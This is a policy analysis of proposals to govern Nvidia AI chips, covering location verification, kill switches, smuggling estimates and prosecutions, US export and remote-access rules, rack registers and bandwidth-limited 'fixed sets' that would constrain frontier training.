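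Intel disabled the serial number after the boycott began, and in April 2000 it decided to leave it out of its next chip. *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette* (McCullagh, 2000) quotes an Intel source who said the gains weren't enough "to overcome the bad rep it would give us". Intel said publicly that it dropped the number because better security technologies were emerging. It denied giving in to privacy groups, but a spokesman admitted to "an element of negativity", according to *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (The Register, 2000). The feature also had few users. Microsoft said it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had.

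The protest changed Intel's product, but Intel's sales showed no sign that buyers left in large numbers. The company reported record revenue of $29.4 billion for 1999, up 12% on the previous year. AMD already sold processors that ran the same software, so *K* was close to zero for most buyers. Company-wide revenue can't show how many more Pentium IIIs Intel would have sold without the serial number, but any loss was too small to stop the company's growth.

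A supplier might therefore abandon an unpopular feature long before many customers leave. Intel could drop the Pentium serial number because it was Intel's own idea and brought in little money. Nvidia can't drop a feature that the law requires, and even its voluntary requirement for neoclouds helps it in Washington, as the serial number never helped Intel.

In the second case, the feature limited what a chip could do. Nvidia announced in February 2021 that its new GeForce RTX 3060 gaming card would run Ethereum mining, a way of earning cryptocurrency, at about half speed. Gamers were struggling to find cards at the time, and miners had made the shortage worse. Nvidia offered miners a separate range of products and later extended the limit to other cards. AMD said it wouldn't restrict mining on its own cards.

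Miners could thus buy unrestricted cards from AMD, which popular mining software already supported. Nvidia nevertheless reported record gaming revenue of $12.5 billion for the year to January 2022, up 61%. Demand exceeded supply for both companies, so AMD couldn't have served every miner who wanted to switch, and gamers bought the Nvidia cards that miners passed over. The revenue figure shows that a company can restrict one group of customers during a shortage and still sell everything it makes, though it doesn't show how many miners changed brands.

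AI chips are similarly scarce in late 2026, but the comparison has limits. A miner could buy a few cards from whichever shop had them, while a frontier developer negotiates for hundreds of thousands of chips and can pay a rival to reserve production years ahead. The mining limit also did not harm gamers, whereas a licence on AI chips would make every customer dependent on the authority, including those who never train a frontier model.

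### Backdoors, trust and sales abroad

Nvidia objects to kill switches mainly because hackers could use them. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares them with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 and whose keys officials could obtain. Researchers found flaws that would have let others tamper with the system, and people distrusted it because officials had access. Nvidia fears that kill switches would damage trust in American technology in the same way. It accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's location finder.

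Trade groups add that customers abroad would buy elsewhere. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another industry group, asked Congress in July 2025 to study feasibility before requiring "burdensome" tracking. According to the article, the argument about lost sales rests on a fear that foreign governments may turn to Huawei if they come to see American chips as surveillance tools, which would weaken the American position that location verification is meant to protect.

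Supporters of location checks reply that the comparison with the Clipper Chip fails. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, points out that the Clipper Chip gave officials a way to read private messages, whereas timing a chip's reply reveals only its rough location. The check can't slow the chip, turn it off or read the data it is processing. In the version the group describes, the company keeps the location data and contacts the government only if it finds credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. Operators of data centres with no internet connection could use inspections instead.

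The group goes too far in claiming that the bill forbids kill switches. The passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as *requiring* one, so a manufacturer could still build one and Congress could still demand one later. Foreign customers have reason to care about that difference, because a system that reports a chip's location could make it easier to enforce a later rule about where the chip may run.

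On security, the supporters are mostly right about location checks and Nvidia is mostly right about licences. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could verify locations without making its products less secure (*Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, 2025). Any extra program on a server can contain bugs, but an attacker gains much less from a program that only reads from the chip than from one that can stop the chip. A licence scheme's signing keys create nearly the same weakness that was central to the Clipper Chip. Even if several parties share the keys, a customer may fear that the legitimate holders will act together against it.

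Nvidia has also changed its position. In 2025 it insisted on customers' consent, but in November 2026 it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Days later its chief executive told a Senate committee that the company had deployed the tool to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia was under severe political pressure at the time, so the decision doesn't prove that it expects no customers to leave. But it evidently considers losing sales a smaller risk than doing nothing.

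### Foreign clouds

Foreign neoclouds are the first customers to face the requirement, and for some of them *b* may be negative. New US rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. If running the location tool brought approval one month sooner, a neocloud that rented out each B200 half the time at $7.80 an hour would gain about $2,800 in revenue per chip, many times the cost of the check.

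Richard Rudometkin, the server seller who was willing to adopt the tool if it helped win approvals, also told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" and worried about "vilifying an entire region". He complained about the extra time that honest customers now spend on compliance, but didn't suggest that they would buy other chips. One seller's view isn't enough to judge the whole market. Supporters promise easier exports, but that depends on officials granting licences faster to customers who use the tool.

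Nvidia itself rewards some buyers for accepting tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud companies in the region already had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Partner status is valuable to a company whose customers ask for Nvidia by name. To move to AMD, the company would have to persuade those customers to port their software, and AMD's advanced chips also need American export approval.

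Huawei's chips would let buyers avoid American controls, but the company can't yet supply many foreign customers. Chinese demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in June 2026, according to ABC News. The trade groups' fear that buyers will leave Nvidia is therefore more plausible for the end of the decade than for the next year or two. Buyers are also more likely to leave over a licence than over a location check. A government building a national AI system could tolerate Washington knowing which city its chips are in, but it would have good reason to avoid chips that Washington could turn off.

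### Chinese buyers

In China, Nvidia has few legal sales left to lose. The $2.4 billion of Hopper chips was about 2% of its revenue for the quarter, and shipments have ended. A new feature could still harden Beijing's attitude toward Nvidia and make its return to the market less likely. Limiting the feature to Nvidia wouldn't send many of these customers to other American chipmakers, because Beijing's push for domestic chips also affects AMD. Any sales Nvidia lost would probably go to Huawei and its Chinese competitors, to the extent that they could make enough chips.

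### US laboratories

Leading US laboratories have little reason to object to a location check, since the sites of their largest data centres are mostly known and Nvidia's requirement doesn't apply to them. A licence requirement for large training runs would be much more likely to drive them to Nvidia's rivals. Anthropic has already done much of the work of porting its software to rival chips, so even a moderate burden could lead it to move its largest runs there.

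OpenAI would have to pay more, but it is big enough to afford it. If porting cost $800 million, moving all the work it was running on 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would cost about $460 per H100-equivalent. If it moved only a tenth of that work, for the runs that needed a licence, the same $800 million would come to about $4,600 per H100-equivalent. OpenAI would also have to weigh the move against its financial ties to Nvidia.

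Meta and SpaceXAI could make similar calculations with fewer chips, though SpaceXAI would have to start almost from nothing.

All these developers would also have to guess how long rival chips would stay exempt. Suppose a licence adds $1,500 a year to the cost of each Nvidia chip, and moving to an equally good rival costs $4,600 per chip. Switching would save money only if the rival stayed exempt for more than about three years, so a developer that expected the same rule to reach TPUs within two would do better to stay with Nvidia.

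## Does the smuggling of Nvidia chips justify starting with Nvidia?

Smuggling is a good reason to start location checks with Nvidia, because nearly all the AI chips known to have reached China illegally are Nvidia's. But smuggled chips made up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so smuggling gives little reason to expect those checks to constrain frontier training in general.

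### How many chips reach China

Nobody can count smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases and from what sellers in China offer. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes many times with different assumptions. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, order large numbers of chips and send some on to China. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers those claims unreliable.

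Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed newer estimate, puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of them arrived in 2025, when smugglers had begun moving the faster Blackwell chips. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and find a buyer, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both ends and combined the results.

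Epoch AI based one estimate on 12 alleged smuggling cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that total because some of the allegations may be false or exaggerated. It then assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and arrived at 530,000 H100-equivalents. Without the discount, the estimate would be about 1.1 million.

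For the other end, it multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sold. It assumed that 38 to 150 vendors were active in 2024 and that each sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result was 700,000 H100-equivalents. The sales range and the 2024 vendor count come from CNAS, so the two groups' estimates don't independently confirm each other.

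Two cases, Super Micro (described below) and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged total. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them when it audited the company in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed, the alleged total falls from 282,000 to 171,000.

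Trade statistics provide a separate check on the scale of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference bought as much computing power per dollar as the servers in the Super Micro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. Differences in how the two countries record goods in transit could explain some of the gap.

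Counts of documented shipments alone are much smaller. The research group C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It counted only shipments whose records named the chip, and a careful smuggler would avoid naming it.

### What prosecutors allege

The table lists five of the main cases. Prosecutors have yet to prove the allegations in any of them except Hao Global, where there was a plea deal. The US cases come mainly from *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), and the chip counts for Super Micro, Aperia and Hao Global come from Epoch AI.

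| Case | Chips | Value | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About 80,000, including B200s and H200s | $2.5 billion of servers sold, at least $510 million of them diverted | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | Three men charged in March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Restricted GPUs, perhaps 8,500 | Over $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
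| Aperia, Singapore | About 10,000 H100s | $250 million | Through Singapore | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | Overseas under labels such as "adapter modules" | Plea deal |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported, 50 H200s stopped | $3.9 million in payments | Malaysia and Thailand | Charged in November 2025 |

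The Earthmade chip count is a rough estimate. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million buys about 1,070 servers, and a typical server of this kind holds eight chips.

The largest case concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors charged a co-founder who sat on its board, a sales manager in Taiwan and a third man. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, the indictment says they directed a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers, which were shipped there through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers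 went to China this way in about three weeks in April and May 2025. Super Micro is not a defendant and told Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters that it had cooperated with investigators.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men also allegedly prepared for inspections by setting out dummy servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of the servers already in China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm while the inspectors were there.

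The number of cases is still growing. On December 8, 2026, Oreskovic reported a further indictment in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*.

Nvidia once called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang also said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let inspectors look inside some boxes.

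### Why the smuggled chips are Nvidia's

Every chip model that Epoch AI names in its 12 cases is Nvidia's, and no AMD chip appears in any of the prosecutions in the table. AMD's advanced chips need export licences too, so the law doesn't explain the difference. A January 2026 rule on sales to China, for example, treats AMD's MI325X the same as Nvidia's H200, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

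AMD's small market share could explain its absence. By September 2025 it had sold about 1.0 million H100-equivalents, against Nvidia's 10.7 million, or 8.5% of the two companies' total. If smugglers chose between them in proportion to sales, about one case in 12 would involve AMD, and the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − 0.085)^12 ≈ 34%.

The lack of AMD smuggling cases is weak evidence that smugglers avoid AMD's chips, partly because journalists and researchers have looked mainly for Nvidia's. C4ADS, for instance, searched only for restricted Nvidia chips.

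The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for Google, whose TPUs provided about a quarter as much computing power as Nvidia's chips. If TPUs were as easy to divert, two or three of the cases should have involved them. But Google and Amazon kept most of their chips in data centres they ran, so smugglers could buy few of them. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) cites two sources who said Google already tracks the location of its AI chips for security.

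Nvidia's chips pass through many more hands. Avellar and Grunewald report that some customers buy from Nvidia and others from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. Others buy from small resellers around the world, which get their stock from a few large distributors. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what a reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" that it planned to divert the chips. Nvidia servers are also in greater demand, because almost any Chinese developer can use one, while a TPU is much less useful without Google's software and the rest of its pod.

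This difference is starting to shrink as Google and Amazon sell chips to other companies and Oracle prepares to rent out TPUs. The first buyers are large companies that would be poor fronts for smugglers, so TPU smuggling will probably stay rare for a few years. But each TPU sold goes into a building that Google doesn't run, where Google's internal tracking may not apply.

AMD's chips are the more immediate gap because AMD sells through many of the same server makers as Nvidia. If location checks made Nvidia's chips riskier to divert, smugglers could order AMD's instead. They couldn't have done so on the same scale in 2025. The estimated 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents equaled nearly half of all the AI computing power AMD had ever sold, and Meta owned about that much of AMD's total. But AMD's output is growing fast, so the gap will matter more by 2027.

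### The case for checking Nvidia first

Nvidia chips provide about 65% of the world's AI computing power but make up nearly all known smuggled chips. For catching smugglers, the second share matters more, so a rule covering only Nvidia would miss little of the current smuggling.

Location checks would also help officials narrow their search. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the Bureau of Industry and Security has "no idea" which exported chips to investigate. With location checks, it could set aside the chips that are probably where they should be and concentrate on the rest. The bureau needs the help because its yearly budget for export enforcement was about $55 million, while smugglers in just three reported cases made about $140 million in profit, by CNAS's estimate.

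The Super Micro case shows what a good cryptographic check could add to an inspection. A dummy server with a copied sticker can fool an inspector, but it can't sign a random challenge with the missing chip's key. The real chip could sign from China, but a check that timed the reply would detect the delay. Fleet Intelligence may not time replies.

Some of the alleged schemes should have been detectable without any feature on the chip. Grunewald reports that the buyer in the Super Micro case was apparently a Bangkok firm called OBON. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. A supplier could have noticed the problem by comparing the order with the customer's business. Location checks would still help with smaller orders, which buyers can justify much more easily.

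### What a location check would miss

A location check does little about chips already in China, which work without Nvidia's software. Investigators could use the serial numbers of missing chips to find out who sold them, but the chips would keep running.

Leading developers may already be using some of these chips. Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites show Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belonged to a drone distributor that had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

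Chinese companies can also get around the check by renting chips abroad. Megaspeed rented Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

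Better enforcement against smuggling probably encourages Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and those chips would pass a location check. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI companies dodge U.S. chip curbs* reports that smuggling became harder in 2025, partly because of US pressure, and that this pushed Chinese companies to carry their data to countries where they could use American chips.

American governance features wouldn't cover Chinese-made chips, but the supply of those chips is limited. IFP estimated that China's production of AI chips would equal 1% to 2% of US production in 2026. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips that year, according to the newsletter AI Central. If each were half as fast as an H100, together they would equal 375,000 H100s, which is less computing power than smugglers are thought to have brought into China in 2025.

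### The remote-access rule

The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 is meant to close the rental route. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the sender knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other restricted places. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold is

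12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s.

That is small for frontier training. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. A run of 10^26 operations would need the capacity of almost forty such data centres to finish in the same time. Splitting the run among them wouldn't avoid the rule, because data centres that share work over a network count as one.

The rule also covers later changes of use, such as when a cloud company imports chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese one. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days from November 19, 2026, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about older arrangements could be challenged.

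Unlike Nvidia's location requirement, the rule applies to chips based on their performance, whoever made them. A cloud company that rents AMD chips to Chinese developers therefore needs the same licence. But a Chinese developer could evade the rule by renting through a front company in Singapore, just as smugglers buy chips through one. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors compare a cloud company's capacity with what it provides to each customer. A verified list of the company's Nvidia chips would give auditors a reliable starting total, but they would have to count other chips separately.

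### What Chinese developers would lose

According to Epoch AI, the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in its list of cases were a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025, so those other sources must have provided about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then have made up

0.66 ÷ (0.66 + 1.2) = 35%

of the computing power in China. The low and high estimates of smuggling give 19% and 57%.

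A new check would affect only chips that smugglers hadn't yet moved. Suppose China's stock of computing power doubles every year, a slower pace than the world's, and a third of the chips it adds each year are smuggled. The table shows what would happen if China found no replacements for the chips it lost.

| Share of new smuggling stopped | Loss of computing power after one year | Loss after two years | Setback after two years |
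|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8% | 13% | 2 months |
| All | 17% | 25% | 5 months |

The setback is the delay in China reaching a given amount of computing power. On these assumptions, it would never exceed about seven months, even if smuggling stopped for good. More renting abroad or more Huawei chips would shorten it.

These averages may understate the effect on training. CNAS looked at 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 and found that only two were trained on Chinese chips. Smuggled H100s and B200s suit large training runs better than the H20s and older Huawei chips that make up much of the rest. CNAS estimates that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China added in 2024, with a median of 10%.

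Stopping smuggling would still leave Chinese developers with enough chips for a frontier training run. A run like Grok 4's, using 146,000 H100s for 100 days, would take about 12% of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China had, excluding smuggled chips. No single developer controls that whole stock, so the loss could matter much more to one company. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek claimed to have 10,000 Nvidia chips, while other estimates were around 50,000. If all of them were H100s, 10,000 could perform 3.4 × 10^25 operations in 100 days and 50,000 could perform 1.7 × 10^26. The extra 40,000 chips would therefore determine whether the company could complete a run of 10^26 operations in that time.

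Delaying training is a more realistic goal, though a delay of a few months would be a modest gain and would also depend on blocking access to rented computing power. With a quarter less computing power, a 100-day training run would take 133 days.

The estimated amount of smuggled computing power ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If every Nvidia chip sold in Southeast Asia had to report its location, counting those that didn't would give a far better estimate of how much computing power China has, but it wouldn't show what developers there are training.

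### Enforcing export controls and constraining training

The smuggling record supports starting with Nvidia if the goal is to enforce export controls, which are meant to keep chips away from particular users. A limit on frontier training everywhere would also have to apply to developers that buy their chips legally. The five leading US developers used 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, about nine times the computing capacity of all the smuggled chips. A location check that ended smuggling would not affect these developers' training.

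Enforcing a worldwide limit on training can also conflict with keeping China behind. Successful enforcement of export controls encourages Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, which no American authority can check or limit. Someone who mainly wanted a worldwide limit might prefer them to rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, where a meter or a licence could apply to their work. Closing that route, as the new rule tries to do, would suit someone who mainly wanted to keep China behind.

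## Could Nvidia's racks and networks be governed instead of single chips?

Nvidia's racks are easier to count than its chips, and limiting the links between racks could slow a large training run without giving anyone the power to turn a chip off. But rules for Nvidia's racks and networks would still miss developers who train on other companies' hardware, and training methods that need little communication between racks would weaken the limit.

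### The rack as the product

Nvidia now sells much of its computing power as complete racks. The GB200 NVL72 put 72 Blackwell chips in one cabinet, and the GB300 version followed. The current model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud Nebius as already running it. Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

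The table combines Nvidia's specifications with the weight and tray count from Particle.news' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt*.

| | One Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 Rubin GPUs in 18 trays |
| Weight | Nearly two tons |
| High-bandwidth memory | 20.7 terabytes |
| Peak speed | 2.9 × 10^17 operations per second (16-bit) or 1.26 × 10^18 (8-bit) |
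| NVLink inside the rack | 216 terabytes per second, or 3 per GPU |
| Links to other racks | 32.4 terabytes per second in both directions together, or 0.45 per GPU |

NVLink is Nvidia's own connection between chips. Each rack has nine NVLink switch units, according to CRN's *Nvidia’s AI Dominance Expands To Networking As It Makes Bigger CPU Push*. Lockwood, who publishes notes on supercomputer hardware, writes that an NVL72 rack contains 5,000 copper cables totaling two miles. NVLink carries almost seven times as much data per chip as the links out of the rack, so developers try to keep the most frequent data exchanges between chips inside one rack, much as Google does inside a TPU pod.

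Network cards connect the rack to other racks through InfiniBand or Ethernet. Nvidia is almost the only seller of InfiniBand, a type of network used in supercomputers, while many companies sell Ethernet equipment.

A training run like Grok 4's would need about 500 of these racks for 100 days, or about 115 racks if it used 8-bit arithmetic.

### Counting racks

To create a register of racks, Nvidia would record at the factory which GPUs, processors and switches it built into each rack, along with a public key for each part. Once the rack was running, its management software would collect a signed reply from every part. A verifier would compare the replies with the register and time them to check the rack's location. The owner would have to explain any missing or unfamiliar parts. Fleet Intelligence already attests Vera Rubin chips, so Nvidia would mainly have to build the register and the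 software that combines the replies.

There are few enough racks to check by hand. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre holds about 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which would fill 556 racks at 72 each. At five minutes per rack, one inspector could examine them all in little more than a working week. A rack is also hard to move unnoticed, because it weighs nearly two tons, needs liquid cooling and, in a data centre of that size, accounts for about 180 kilowatts of power. By comparison, a typical server in the smuggling cases holds only eight chips.

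But a smuggler could slide out a rack's trays, each with four GPUs, and leave the cabinet behind. A count of cabinets would miss the theft, so the register would still depend on each chip's key and wouldn't be much more secure than attesting the chips separately. It would also need constant updating. If 0.45% of GPUs need replacing each year, the 100-megawatt data centre would replace about 180 annually. A register of racks would also leave out the smaller units Nvidia sells, including a four-GPU version of Vera Rubin.

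### Reporting the size of a cluster

A list of racks doesn't show how many of them are working together. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of recent US export controls, notes that advanced training depends more on clustering many chips efficiently than on each chip's performance.

The US has based rules on cluster size before. Ansari notes that an October 2023 executive order required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. About 350 Vera Rubin racks would reach 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and about 80 would in 8-bit. Export rules also restrict the use of chips in supercomputers above certain thresholds, but officials have no automatic way to check compliance. IFP's *The H20 Problem* concludes that Tencent very likely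 broke those rules and that DeepSeek probably did too.

Network equipment could help check the size of a cluster. Each network card would sign a record of the devices it exchanges data with and how much it sends, and each switch would sign a list of what is plugged into its ports. A verifier would combine these into a map, add up the peak speeds of the connected chips and compare the total with the size the operator had declared. If the cluster was too large, an auditor would investigate. In a stricter version, the cards would block connections beyond the permitted number.

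Nvidia would have to build protected keys and signed reports into its cards and switches, and keep operators from replacing the firmware. Some of the groundwork exists, since InfiniBand's management software already maps every device on the network to route traffic.

Traffic records could also help distinguish training from other work. Ansari reports that software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power, network traffic and chip activity. But nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work. It also becomes less accurate when a developer splits a job among several cloud companies.

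An operator could also hide a cluster's size by splitting it in two and passing data between the halves through ordinary servers. The map would then show two smaller clusters. Auditors might still notice heavy traffic to those servers, unless the operator had replaced Nvidia's network cards with another company's, which would eliminate the reports.

### The fixed set

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed limiting clusters through a "fixed set" of chips. A government could then let a foreign customer buy capable chips without letting it combine them into a large training cluster. In outline:

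1. The manufacturer assigns each chip to an approved group and stores the group's public keys in it.
2. When the machines start, each chip sends the others a random number to sign and checks the signatures against its stored keys.
3. Chips that pass communicate at full speed.
4. The chip's circuits hold traffic with any other device to a low limit. The chip keeps computing, so a failed check costs the owner bandwidth but doesn't disable the chip.

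The scheme requires no approval after the sale, so a foreign authority can't use it to turn chips off. Nvidia would have to build authentication and a speed limit into every route off the chip, including the connection to the server's main processor, and create a secure way to add replacement chips to a group. According to Ansari, the RAND researchers suggested adapting the H100's debugging counters and adding logic to enforce a maximum, though an owner who controls the firmware might bypass it. A version with new circuits might not arrive until near the end of the decade, because Nvidia has already set its product plans through 2028.

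Scher and Thiergart describe a version that could come sooner. Operators would arrange chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only enough bandwidth outside it to carry text to and from users. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the data centre but wouldn't have to see the customer's code. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, includes fixed sets among the features that could earn a chip a security certificate. Chips without a certificate would face tighter export controls.

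A single Vera Rubin rack would make a convenient fixed set because its NVLink connections already end at its edge. At 40% of its 8-bit peak speed, one rack would take about 230 days to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Eight racks together, which Lockwood describes as Nvidia's standard larger block, would take 29 days.

### Training over slow links

A bandwidth limit separates training from inference only if training needs much more communication, which it does with ordinary methods. Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model on many racks. Each rack holds a full copy, which takes up about 16 of its 20.7 terabytes of memory, and computes for 20 seconds per training step. It then has to send two terabytes of gradients. A rack that generates a million tokens a second for users sends out about four megabytes a second. A limit of 40 megabytes a second, similar to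 a good home broadband connection, would leave plenty of room for inference.

Developers can train models with less communication between chips. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups average their changes. The table compares ordinary training with a version that averages every 500 steps and compresses the data eightfold. It assumes that the chips wait while the data moves.

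| Limit on each rack's outgoing data | Slowdown with ordinary training | Slowdown with infrequent averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None (about 16 terabytes per second) | Under 1% | Negligible |
| 40 megabytes per second | 2,500 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 megabytes per second | 25,000 times | 7 times |

If the racks also sent data while they computed, the slowdown at 40 megabytes a second would disappear. The stricter limit would still slow training, but it would leave no spare bandwidth for inference.

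These figures cover only communication time. When many copies train separately for long periods they drift apart, so averaging them works less well and the run may need more operations to reach the same quality. Public runs over ordinary internet connections also remain far below the frontier. The largest to appear by early 2026 trained a model of about 70 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, which takes roughly

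6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^12 ≈ 4 × 10^23 operations.

Grok 4's run was more than a thousand times larger. Google trains much bigger models across several data centres, but over fast private links that a fixed set would block.

A bandwidth limit would probably delay a frontier run today, but it may become less effective as methods for training with less bandwidth improve. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could link sites with as few as 5,000 chips for a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

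Reinforcement learning is harder to limit. Its rollouts are mostly text, so a developer could generate them on hundreds of restricted racks and send them to one unrestricted cluster for training. The racks would occasionally need updated copies of the model. At one byte per parameter, sending a trillion-parameter model to each rack at 40 megabytes a second would take about seven hours. That delay is inconvenient but workable in a project that lasts weeks.

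### Nvidia's share of the network

Networking brought in $14.8 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to late April 2026, about a fifth of the total. IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) gives Nvidia 21.5% of revenue from data-centre Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026, just ahead of Arista's 20.7%. At least for switches, these independent figures don't support Nvidia's claim to investors that Spectrum-X, its Ethernet product line for AI, was larger than all its Ethernet competitors combined, as reported in Moomoo's *Nvidia Q1 FY2027 earnings conference call*.

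Counting only switches in AI clusters gives Nvidia a larger share because it includes InfiniBand. Ethernet made up more than two-thirds of those sales in 2025, according to the market research firm Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026). Nvidia and Celestica, a Canadian manufacturer, together had nearly half of the Ethernet part. If Nvidia had half of their joint share, and all of the remaining third was its InfiniBand, its share of switch sales in AI clusters was about

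1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 50%.

That is less than Nvidia's 65% share of AI computing power, and it may be falling. Celestica led in Ethernet switches for AI clusters in the second quarter of 2026, with Nvidia second, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*. IEEE ComSoc's *Ethernet gains on InfiniBand in data center connectivity market* (2026) reports that some analysts expect Ethernet to reach 70% to 80% of the ports in these networks.

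Governance features on Nvidia's switches would miss many clusters of Nvidia chips, because owners can connect the racks with Ethernet switches from Celestica, Arista or Cisco. Many of those switches use Broadcom's chips, so a rule for switches would have to cover Broadcom as well. A limit inside Nvidia's GPUs would avoid this gap because it would apply on any network.

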